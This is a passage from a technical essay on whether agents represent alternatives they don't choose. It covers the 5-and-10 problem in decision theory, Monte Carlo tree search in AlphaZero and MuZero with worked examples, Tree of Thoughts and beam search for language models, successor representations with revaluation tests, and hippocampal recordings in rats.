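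### Repairs and what they cost

The best-known fix prevents an agent from proving much about its own choice. Vladimir Nesov suggested it, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) sets it out. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

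With the two bills, suppose the agent's proof system proved that taking the 10 yields 0. It can also prove from the world's code that taking the 10 yields 10. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take the 10, so the system also proves that the agent doesn't take it. The rule then makes the agent take the 10, so the system has proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove that taking the 10 yields 0, and the agent is left with the sensible conditionals.

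The rule works, but Benson-Tilsen describes it as deliberate sabotage of the agent's self-knowledge and doubts that an agent able to edit its own code would keep it. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action that has probability 0, but in one framework this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that the rule can fail to block spurious conditionals. Suppose an agent always pictures a number before choosing it, and brain scans show it picturing only 5. Choosing 10 would then contradict the scans, so anything follows from its choosing 10, even though nobody has directly proved that it won't. This doesn't seem to defeat the version with an oracle, because the two facts together imply that the agent won't choose 10, and the oracle would report that this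 is provable. The objection is fair for a real program with a limited search, which might find the contradiction without concluding that the agent won't choose 10.

An agent could also learn what its actions lead to by occasionally taking each of them at random. Demski and Garrabrant note that this helps only if the agent makes similar choices many times and can't predict when it is about to explore. If it could predict this, it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Even then, an action may have different results when others don't expect it. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. Exploration would make stealing look attractive, because the interviewer might not predict a random, one-off theft and it might go unpunished, but an agent that stole as a matter of policy wouldn't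 get the job.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the premise "my algorithm returns B" can be impossible only for an agent that is certain which algorithm it runs. For an agent that isn't certain, the premise describes a possible situation in which it runs a different algorithm. Humans are nearly always uncertain in this way, but an artificial agent with access to its source code may not be. For agents that are certain, Kocurek suggests treating a counterpossible as a shift in what its terms mean, but grants that which shifts are reasonable depends on context.

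The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain not to take the action, this gives 0/0. Any small chance of taking it avoids the division by zero, but the answer can still be silly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would be malfunctioning if it did. If that is why it goes left, its estimate is well defined but doesn't help it choose.

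In *Understanding Trust*, Demski reports Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the theorem. Avoiding the theorem would block step 5 of the argument, but it wouldn't by itself settle what an agent should expect from an action that it knows it won't take.

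Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the problem to comparing options. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action yields at least 7. A spurious proof can't lead it to take the 5, because taking the 5 would yield less than 7 and contradict the proof. But this agent never has to work out what the other bill would yield. If it instead has a fallback and switches only to something provably better, it has to evaluate the fallback too, and the problem returns.

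A less drastic approach is to take the set of actions as given. Garrabrant's later work on Cartesian frames starts from a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that assigns a resulting world $a \cdot e$ to each pair of an option $a$ and an environment $e$. Every option then has a result, including those the agent never takes, so considering an untaken option doesn't require an impossible premise. This is close to McCarthy's method of cutting a machine's output wires and feeding in signals by hand.

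The drawback is that someone must first divide the world into agent and environment, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as "most of the work". A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* similarly points out that one proposed fix, withholding the agent's source code from its proof system, restores the barrier between agent and world. Benson-Tilsen considers asking what *other* programs would get in the agent's place. This gives the right payoffs but doesn't capture an agent's ability to recognise copies of itself by reasoning about its own output, which was much of the reason for studying these agents.

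### Whether a deliberating agent can predict itself

Philosophers have also disputed whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own options while it deliberates. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that it can. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. If an agent is sure that it will choose well and has worked out that A is best, it is sure that it won't choose B. On Levi's view, B is then no longer an option, so the agent has nothing left to decide.

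Spohn's argument concerns bets, which decision theorists often use to measure probabilities. At the junction, A is worth 5 and B is worth 3, and the agent is about to take A. Someone offers it a bet that costs 1 and pays 4 if it takes B. If it accepts the bet and takes B, it ends up with 3 + 4 − 1 = 6, which is more than the 5 it would get from A, so it should do both. We can't infer from its acceptance how likely it thought B was before the offer, because the bet changed what B was worth.

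The philosophers James Joyce and Alan Hájek reply that an agent can have such probabilities. If a bet changes the probability it is meant to measure, it measures that probability badly, but the probability may still exist. This seems right, so Levi's argument is the more serious one. It is strongest when the agent is certain of its choice. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.9 still has something to decide, and its probabilities can change as it deliberates. Even certainty need not stop an agent from comparing its options. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people know they will take the ten dollars and still see that taking the five would leave them worse off, although they may have to imagine something absurd, such as being blind, to explain why they would take the five.

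A program built to do something other than what it predicts it will do can't contain an accurate predictor of its own choice. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"*, which its author published without endorsing it, argues that if a program contained a subroutine that returned its choice, it could run the subroutine and do something else. This doesn't show that no program can know its choice in advance, and a commenter points out that many particular algorithms are easy to predict.

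Predicting its own choice doesn't by itself stop an agent from comparing its options. The five-and-ten agent goes wrong because it uses a fact about its own output to work out what the other action would yield. To avoid this, an agent may need to estimate the result of each option without assuming what it will finally choose. The look-ahead program does this without any special rule, since its map leaves out its own choice. It compares its options even when its choice is predictable, so a probe that predicts a network's action from an early hidden state doesn't show that the network had already ruled out the alternative.

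## How search algorithms hold options and settle on one

The look-ahead program can follow both routes from the junction because there are only two and each ends after one step. No program can follow every line of play in chess or Go to the end of the game, so a program for these games has to choose which moves to explore and for how long. It therefore represents the alternatives only partially, and may list a move without ever working out where it leads.

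### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the program combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible future positions step by step. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move, called its prior, and a number that estimates how the game will turn out. The search uses the priors to select which moves to explore first and the estimates to evaluate the positions it reaches.

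AlphaZero took this search almost unchanged from an earlier Go program, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe in detail. For every legal move $a$ in a position, the search stores the prior $P(a)$, the number of times $n(a)$ it has tried the move, and the average evaluation $Q(a)$ of the positions it reached that way. It then runs many simulations, each with four steps:

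1. Selection: starting from the current position (the root), the search takes the move with the highest score under the rule below, and repeats this in each new position until it reaches one that it hasn't evaluated.
2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree and lists the legal moves there, each with its prior and a count of zero.
3. Evaluation: it takes the network's estimate for the new position.
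4. Backup: it goes back along the path to the root, adding 1 to the count of each move on the way and including the new estimate in each move's average.

When the simulations run out, the program makes its final choice. In matches, it plays the root move with the most visits.

The score in the selection step is

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to the position in which the search is choosing, and $c$ is a constant that sets how strongly it favours moves it has rarely tried. The second term is large for a move with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search tries that move and grows slowly while the search is trying others.

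The score program at the junction also ranks its actions by a number $Q$, but these are cached values from earlier trips. AlphaZero's averages come from positions its search generates by applying the rules of the game, so they do depend on where the moves lead.

### Eight simulations with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, with priors of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that every simulation through A returns an evaluation of 0.1, every one through B returns 0.5, and every one through C would return 0.2. Let $c$ be 1.5, and let an unvisited move have $Q=0$. The root starts with one visit, from its own evaluation. (The published formula counts only visits to the moves, which would make all three scores 0 on the first simulation.)

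On the first simulation, A scores 0 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 1/1 = 0.9, B scores 0.45 and C scores 0.15, so the search tries A. Its average becomes 0.1. In its second term, the denominator doubles from 1 to 2 while $\sqrt{N}$ rises only from 1 to 1.41, so the term falls from 0.9 to 0.64. The full run goes as follows:

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A |
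| 2 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | A |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.26 | B |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 | B |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.34 | B |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.37 | A |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | B |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.42 | B |

The counts are 3 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C, so the program plays B. It would have played A if it had chosen the move with the highest prior. In the full-size system, AlphaGo Zero, search raised the network's Elo rating from 3,055, when it played its most probable move without looking ahead, to 5,185. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

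Move C shows that a program can list a move, and even compare it with others, without examining it. C is on the list from the start, and the program compares its score with the others all eight times it chooses where to look next. But the search never makes the move or evaluates the position after it, so the 0 in place of its average is a placeholder. C's count in the final comparison is also 0, because its prior is low and the program ran few simulations, not because the search learned anything about the move's consequences.

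We can check this by changing the evaluations. If B led to 0.05 instead of 0.5, the counts would be 6, 2 and 0, and the program would play A. If C led to 0.9 instead of 0.2, it would be by far the best move, but all eight simulations would go as before and the program would still play B. So the choice depends on what follows from B but not on what follows from C. B meets all four conditions for having options (listing, consequences, comparison and dependence), while C fails the consequences condition. A program can therefore represent some of its alternatives and not others in the same decision.

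More simulations don't necessarily solve the problem. With the same constants, a move with a prior of 1% scores 0.42 by the 800th simulation, so the search won't have tried it if another move has kept an average of 0.5. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training, and its Go network assigns probabilities to 362 moves. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root so that it may try any move. Even so, Danihelka et al. (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network if the search doesn't visit every move at the root.

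### When the search commits

Commitment is the point in a computation after which information about the other options no longer changes the action. In AlphaZero it can come before the search ends, because the final choice depends on the visit counts. After six simulations in the example, the counts for A, B and C are 3, 3 and 0. With two simulations left, C can't win, whatever it leads to. After seven, the counts are 3, 4 and 0, so A can at most tie with B. If the program breaks ties in favour of B, it has already committed, and the eighth simulation can't change the choice. If it breaks them in favour of A, it commits when it selects B for the eighth simulation.

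If the search continues, the three scores move closer together. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) also describes this tendency. By the 19th simulation the scores are 0.66, 0.65 and 0.65, and the 20th simulation goes to C. If C does lead to 0.9, it has the highest average from then on, but B already has 12 visits, and C doesn't overtake B in visits until the 32nd simulation. A program that stopped after 25 simulations would play B even though its stored averages favored C.

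Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, identify this delay as a weakness of choosing by visit count. They show that the counts, expressed as proportions, approximate the set of probabilities $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}.$$

The first sum rewards moves with high averages, and the second penalises departures from the prior. The weight $\lambda$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the prior matters less as the search goes on. Grill and colleagues propose calculating these probabilities directly and choosing the action from them. In the example with 25 simulations, this would give C a probability of about 0.63, even though it has only 6 visits. Both methods use the same information in the tree but commit to a move at different points.

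Other versions fix in advance when the search will narrow its options, so anyone inspecting the program can tell exactly when each candidate drops out. Gumbel AlphaZero, which Danihelka et al. introduced, samples a set of candidate moves at the root and eliminates the weaker half in each round until one is left. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) applies the method to chemical engineering. Its search gives 16 candidates 3 simulations each, then gives the best 8 another 6 each, the best 4 another 12 each, and the last 2 another 28 each, for a total of 200.

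The same program fills in an estimated value for actions it hasn't tried, so a value next to an action doesn't show that the search tried it. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that acting on such values can be catastrophic where one bad move ends the game, and restricts the final choice to actions the search has tried.

A researcher looking for unchosen options also has to inspect the program's memory before it discards them. After AlphaGo Zero plays a move, it keeps the part of the tree below that move for its next search and discards the rest, including the states that would have followed from the moves it didn't play. A researcher who looked at its memory one move later would find no trace of A, although the program tried A three times.

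### Consequences from a learned model

AlphaZero has the rules of the game built in, so its search tree holds the exact position that would follow from each move it tries. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced a successor, MuZero, which has to learn what its actions lead to. One part of MuZero's network turns the board or screen into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value. The search runs much as it does in AlphaZero, but the tree holds hidden states instead of positions.

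Training adjusts the network only to predict rewards, values and move probabilities accurately, so a hidden state need not match the real situation or contain enough information to reconstruct it. At the junction, such a program might represent that B leads to a reward of 3 without representing a well. That still seems to count as attaching a consequence to B, because the predicted reward depends on the action and affects the choice. But a researcher who searched the hidden state for the well could fail to find it and wrongly conclude that the program never looked ahead along route B.

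MuZero's tree can also contain events that can't happen in the game, because the program checks which moves are legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can try an illegal move or continue past the end of the game, although the network quickly learns to give very low probabilities to moves that never occur in its training data. So MuZero only predicts the consequences of an option, and it may get them wrong in ways that AlphaZero can't.

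MuZero's predictions worked well in Go, where it trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds but still matched a search that used the real rules when given up to 10 seconds. On Atari video games, extra search helped much less, and performance levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero played these games well even with a single simulation, which means choosing by the priors alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training, the network had absorbed the benefits of search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) similarly reports that planning in MuZero is most useful during learning, for generating experience and working out what the network should learn from it. A trained network may therefore pick good actions without comparing alternatives, because searches during training already compared them.

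In the game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero learned an effective policy with only 6 simulations per move in training, so at least two of the 8 possible actions went unexamined at every decision. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, a variant for problems with too many actions to enumerate, such as those with continuous controls. It is designed to consider only a sample of the actions, so its search leaves out others that the agent could take.

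### Pruning and beam search

In the longer run of the example, the search went 19 simulations without selecting C, but C's entry stayed in the tree and its score kept rising. Other methods save time by pruning, which means permanently dropping options.

Some pruning is safe. Traditional chess programs such as Stockfish use alpha-beta search, which drops a move once it has shown that the move can't beat an alternative. Suppose a program has found that move A guarantees a score of 5, and then finds a reply to move B that would hold the program to 3. It can drop B without looking at the opponent's other replies, because a good opponent would never allow it more than 3.

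Beam search prunes options without proving that they are worse. It builds several partial plans in parallel, extends each by one step, scores the results and keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. Suppose it keeps two, and the possible first steps A, B and C score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. It deletes C and never returns to it, even if C would have led to a perfect plan two steps later.

Next, suppose that extending A gives plans AA and AB with scores of 0.7 and 0.65, while both extensions of B score below 0.5. The search keeps AA and AB, which both start with A, so it has already committed to its first action even though it still holds two alternatives. The number of candidates a search holds is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular choice is still open, which depends on where the candidates differ.

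### Search wrapped around a language model

A language model normally writes one token after another and doesn't go back to revise them. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds a search that lets the model try several lines of reasoning. Each step in the tree is a "thought", a piece of text such as one line of a calculation. The model proposes several next thoughts and evaluates how promising each one is. An ordinary program then selects which branches to extend and which to drop, and can return to an earlier branch if one fails. Yao and colleagues found large improvements on the Game of 24 (a number puzzle), creative writing and small crosswords.

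*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with a Game of 24 puzzle, where the goal is to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model proposes three first steps and rates each as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". One possible step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. From there, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24 solve the puzzle. Another is 4 × 9 = 36, which leaves 10, 13 and 36, and these can't make 24. If the model rates this step "impossible", the program drops it.

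The system as a whole lists options, attaches consequences to them and compares them. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as keeping several candidate states in parallel and delaying commitment to one path. But the language model inside the system need not do any of this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* formally defines the evaluator as scoring one partial solution at a time. When the model rates the branch with 10, 13 and 36 left, its prompt contains the original puzzle and that branch, but need not contain the rival branch with 4, 4 and 10 left. A researcher who probed the model's hidden state during this call might find nothing about the rival branch, even though the surrounding program has it in memory and will compare the two ratings.

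A designer could instead put all three branches in one prompt and ask the model to pick the best, in which case its hidden state might well represent several of them. So for a system like this, one has to say whether the claim about alternatives concerns the model or the whole system. The claim is easier to test for the whole system, because its branches are stored as readable text and anyone can check which ones it generated, scored and dropped. It is also easy to change the rating of a dropped branch from "impossible" to "sure" and see whether the answer changes.

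Later work has mostly changed the search and the scoring. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, describes these systems in the terms of older search research. Sharon finds that designers tend to use best-first search, which always extends the most promising branch, for short problems with predictable steps. For long problems, they tend to use methods that look further ahead, including Monte Carlo tree search. Language Agent Tree Search, described in *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), combines Monte Carlo tree search with the model's own evaluations and observations from the real environment. Its tree therefore includes some results of actions the agent actually tried, whereas a purely imagined branch contains only the model's predictions. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) criticises existing versions for taking a fixed number of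 reasoning steps, which can be too many for an easy problem or too few for a hard one.

### Whether the outer search still helps

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. It is less clear that these models benefit from an added search algorithm. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested beam search with eight open models, six of them reasoning models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B fell sharply once the beam held more than two candidates. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, which make better use of long reasoning on hard problems, accuracy stayed flat or fell as the beam grew, even though wider beams used more computation.

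This is decent evidence against wide beams for these models, but not against outer search in general. Agarwal and colleagues kept the partial answers to which the model assigned the highest probability, which may still be wrong. Many systems instead use a process reward model, a separate network trained to score individual steps of reasoning. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that search guided by such a model raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to about the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version on three sets of mathematics problems. Neither version of Qwen2.5 is a reasoning model, so this result doesn't conflict with the one for R1.

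Step scores can also be unreliable. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compared several tree searches with best-of-N, which generates several complete solutions and picks the highest-scoring one. On 23 problems, with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the tree searches used more compute and did no better. The scores became less reliable deeper into the reasoning, so the searches were pruning branches based on bad scores. This was a small test on a single model, but the same problem could affect any system that drops branches early. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) still argues for beam search on long tasks where success is rare and small errors accumulate, because pruning concentrates compute on the most promising partial solutions.

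None of these experiments tests a full Tree of Thoughts system with a current frontier model, so how much such a model would gain is still unknown. One plausible reason for small gains is that a reasoning model can already propose an approach, reject it and try another within a single chain of thought. The outer program would then store one growing text instead of several branches, and its record would no longer show which alternatives the model was still considering.

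## Scoring actions without look-ahead, and the behavioural tests that reveal it

A tree search generates at least some of the states that would follow from an action before it compares that action with others. Many agents skip this step and rank actions by numbers they already have, such as policy probabilities, cached values or expected future visits to states. These numbers differ greatly in the information they contain about actions the agent doesn't take.

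### Probabilities and cached values

A policy network for the junction might output a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out well or, if the network learns by imitation, of actions that people took. So the 0.1 could mean that B led to less reward than A in training, that the agent has rarely tried B, or that one in ten of the people it imitates chose B. In each case, the network could output 0.1 without having any information about the well.

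Probabilities can also leave out how good the actions are. Networks usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax formula,

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta x(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta x(b)}},$$

where $x(a)$ is the score of action $a$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula favours high scores. If $\beta$ is 1.1, scores of 5 and 3 give probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, but so do scores of 105 and 103. A network that has settled on A completely gives every other action a probability of 0, so its output no longer even ranks the actions it rejects.

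A cached value tells us a little more, because it estimates the total reward that will follow. Suppose state 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which has a reward of 10, while state 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which has a reward of 1. An agent can learn a value $V$ for each state by applying this update after every step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\,[R(s')+\gamma V(s')-V(s)].$$

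Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and all values start at 0. On the first trip from state 1, the agent leaves $V(1)$ at 0, because $V(3)$ is still 0, and then raises $V(3)$ to 5. After the second trip $V(1)$ is 2.25 and $V(3)$ is 7.5, and after the third they are 4.5 and 8.75.

With enough trips, $V(1)$ approaches 9. This value doesn't record states 3 and 5, and it would be the same if a reward of 9 came on the next step. The agent also changes $V(1)$ only when it passes through state 1, and the tests below exploit this weakness.

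### The successor representation

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores expected future visits instead of expected reward. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define it as a table $M$ with an entry for each pair of states:

$$M(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}[s_{t+1}=s']\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

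The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at that step and 0 if it isn't, so $M(s,s')$ counts the visits to $s'$ that the agent can expect after $s$, with later visits discounted. The agent stores the reward $R$ of each state separately and gets the value of a state by multiplying and adding:

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

In the example, the two starting states have these entries:

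| Start | Visits to 3 | Visits to 4 | Visits to 5 | Visits to 6 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

This agent's values are the ones that cached learning converges towards, but it also stores where each starting point leads. An agent that chooses between actions can keep a separate row for each action, so it can have a row for B even if it always takes A. Such an agent meets the four conditions for having options: it lists both actions, attaches consequences to each, compares them and acts on the result. It does this without simulating anything, so representing what would follow from an untaken action doesn't require look-ahead.

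The agent can also learn the table much as it would learn cached values, by adjusting each entry after each step. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* therefore suggests that choices that appear to come from a model of the world may use the same kind of mechanism as habits.

The table still holds less information about B than a map would. Carvalho and colleagues note that it discards the individual transitions and keeps only their accumulated effect. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the trade-off in terms of distance. A one-step model's predictions get worse the further ahead the agent runs it, while methods like the successor representation directly estimate which states the agent will reach many steps later. These estimates also assume that the agent will follow its usual policy after the first action, so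 they reflect what usually follows B, which may not be the best continuation.

### Swapping the rewards and swapping the links

A revaluation test changes part of what an agent has learned and checks whether its choices elsewhere change too. After the agent has learned both sequences, the experimenter makes one of two changes:

- In the reward test, state 5 now pays 1 and state 6 pays 10.
- In the transition test, the rewards stay put, but state 3 now leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5.

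The agent then gets experience starting only from states 3 and 4. Finally, it has to choose between states 1 and 2, which it hasn't visited since the change. State 2 is now the better choice in both tests.

An agent with cached values revises $V(3)$ and $V(4)$, but its values for states 1 and 2 remain 9 and 0.9, so it chooses state 1 both times. A plain policy network also fails because nothing has changed its action probabilities at the start state.

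An agent that uses the successor representation chooses correctly when the rewards change but not when the links change. When the rewards change, the agent updates $R$, and its old visit counts now give 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for state 1 and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for state 2, so it switches to state 2. When the links change, the agent learns that state 3 leads to state 6, but its row for state 1 still predicts 0.9 visits to state 5. It therefore computes the old value of 9 for state 1 and makes the wrong choice.

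A look-ahead agent follows its updated map from 1 to 3 to 6 and from 2 to 4 to 5, and picks state 2.

| What the agent uses | Rewards swapped | Links swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Policy probabilities | Fails | Fails |
| Cached values | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation | Passes | Fails |
| Look-ahead | Passes | Passes |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* points out that researchers had traditionally taken success in either test as a sign of planning with a model, because both involve a reward some steps away from the choice. The table shows why success in the reward test alone is not enough to show such planning.

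An agent that uses the successor representation can also choose wrongly after some changes of reward. Suppose route B forks, with a well worth 3 on one side and an empty barn on the other, and the agent always turns towards the well, so its row for B records no visits to the barn. If someone then puts a reward of 8 in the barn, the agent still values B at 3 and takes A for 5. A look-ahead program that follows both branches finds the reward of 8.

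### What people do, and what AI agents do

In the older experiments, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. After moderate training the rat presses less, but after extensive training it tends to keep pressing. Daw and colleagues explained this in 2005 by proposing that the brain has two systems, one that looks ahead and one that uses cached values, and that whichever has the less uncertain estimates takes control. But these experiments changed only the reward, as Carvalho and colleagues observe, so a rat with a successor representation and no look-ahead could also have pressed less.

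Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) therefore ran both tests on people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. Participants first learned two sequences of three stimuli, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then saw only the second half of each sequence, with either the rewards or the links swapped, and chose between the two starting stimuli.

People adapted to both changes, which a pure successor representation can't do. But they did significantly better when the rewards had changed than when the links had, whereas an agent using only look-ahead should have done equally well on both. Momennejad and colleagues tested whether this was because people learn new rewards faster than new links. They added a test like the one with the barn, in which a reward appeared somewhere that participants had learned to avoid. Only a reward had changed, so fast learning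 about rewards should have made the test easy. People did about as badly as they had with swapped links, so faster reward learning can't explain the difference. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people mix the two strategies.

The successes with swapped links are harder to interpret. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that people simulate the sequences offline, outside the choice itself. Carvalho and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, in which the learner tracks which of its predictions vary together. If the predictions for states 1 and 3 covaried in the first phase, revising the one for state 3 also revises the one for state 1, even though state 1 never reappears. On either account, a participant could have an up-to-date prediction for state 1 before the question comes. Passing the transition test is therefore good evidence against a simple successor representation, but it doesn't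 show that the person looked ahead when choosing. It is still unknown how people acquire a successor representation, according to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*.

Researchers have run parts of this test on AI agents. As the worked example predicts for a change of reward, the agents in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) could navigate to a new goal at once, because their table of visits doesn't depend on where the rewards are. The two tasks in *The LoCA Regret* also differ only in their rewards, so an agent that adapts quickly might be looking ahead or using something more like stored visits. To tell which, an experimenter would have to change the links as well as the rewards, and keep the agent away from the starting states.

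An agent that looks ahead can also fail these tests. If it is slow to update its learned map, it will simulate both options using the old links and choose wrongly.

The test is harder to set up for a language model that reads the whole task in its prompt. The experimenter can leave state 1 out of the second phase, but the model can still use the text about state 1 when it reads about the new link from state 3. Sion notes that the prompt for a maze described in text may contain enough information to reconstruct the unchosen route. A right answer then shows that the model combined the old and new facts, which a model with only a stored score for each letter couldn't do reliably. It doesn't show whether the model simulated the routes one after the other.

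### Activity that runs ahead of a rat

Psychologists call a rat's pausing and turning at a junction vicarious trial and error. It is a fairly weak sign of deliberation, because a rat can hold information about both routes without hesitating, and a pause can have several causes. The hippocampal sweeps that Johnson and Redish recorded are better evidence. A rat can take only one route at a time, so at least part of this activity represented a route it didn't take.

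Later recordings have often been about the route the animal actually takes. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* used activity in those two areas to predict whether a rat would go left or right while the rat was still on the stretch that both routes share. About 38% of the recorded cells in one part of the hippocampus, and 24% of those in the prefrontal cortex, fired preferentially for one side on inbound runs. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* reports that small groups of hippocampal cells, about 11 per group on average, identified which of four routes a rat would take while it was still in the start box. The activity distinguished even the two routes that led to the same goal, so it carried information about more than the destination.

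In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, rats waited in a start box before looking for food in one of three wells. About 64% of the cells active in the box represented the animals' outbound paths. In one trial the paper illustrates, the activity first represented the correct well and the way to it.

These results about the coming choice are impressive, but they resemble a probe that predicts which letter a language model is about to output. Activity along the route the animal passes up is still the important observation for the question about alternatives. Sion mentions related studies that found hippocampal sequences running towards remembered goals, and warns against treating all of these as one phenomenon, since they differ physiologically.

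Carvalho and colleagues review evidence that the hippocampus may itself hold a successor representation, which could explain some forward-looking activity without a sweep. When a rat runs along a track in one direction, its place cells, which fire at particular locations, come to fire further back along the track, as expected if they encode future visits. On this account, a cell fires before the rat reaches the cell's usual location because of a stored prediction. Stored predictions are a weaker explanation for activity that runs down one arm and then the other, since they would more naturally make cells for both arms fire together.

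Sequences might also update stored values instead of guiding the current choice. During rest, hippocampal cells replay past routes forwards and backwards. In Mattar and Daw's 2018 model, this replay uses information about a reward to update the values of the places that lead to it. If a sweep at the junction did the same, the rat would be evaluating a route for later use, and its current choice might not depend on the result.

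### Two outcomes are not two options

In the forked-tube task, an experimenter drops a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and a child has to catch it without knowing which of the two exits it will come from. If the child puts a hand under each exit on the first trial, a natural explanation is that the child represents both possible exits.

Later trials are weaker evidence, because by then a learner could cover both exits without representing where the ball might go. If the ball is equally likely to take either exit, covering one catches it half the time and covering both catches it every time. The learner could store values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for the three hand positions and choose the highest. Covering only one exit isn't conclusive either, since a child might know the ball could take either and still guess one.

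But the two exits are possible outcomes of one event, not options the child chooses between. The child's options are to cover the left exit, the right one or both. A child who covers both may not have considered doing anything else. At the junction, by contrast, the look-ahead program has two options and is certain where each route leads. Yudkowsky distinguishes these two senses of "could", one for what might happen and one for what an agent can bring about.

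A successor representation can blur the difference between chance events and the agent's own later choices, because its counts average over both. An expected count of 0.5 visits to the barn might mean that wind blows the agent there half the time, or that the agent chooses to go there half the time. Separate rows for each action distinguish the two at the first step but not at later ones. A researcher who decoded the 0.5 from a network's hidden state couldn't tell from that number whether the network represents a later choice.

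### Options that come to mind

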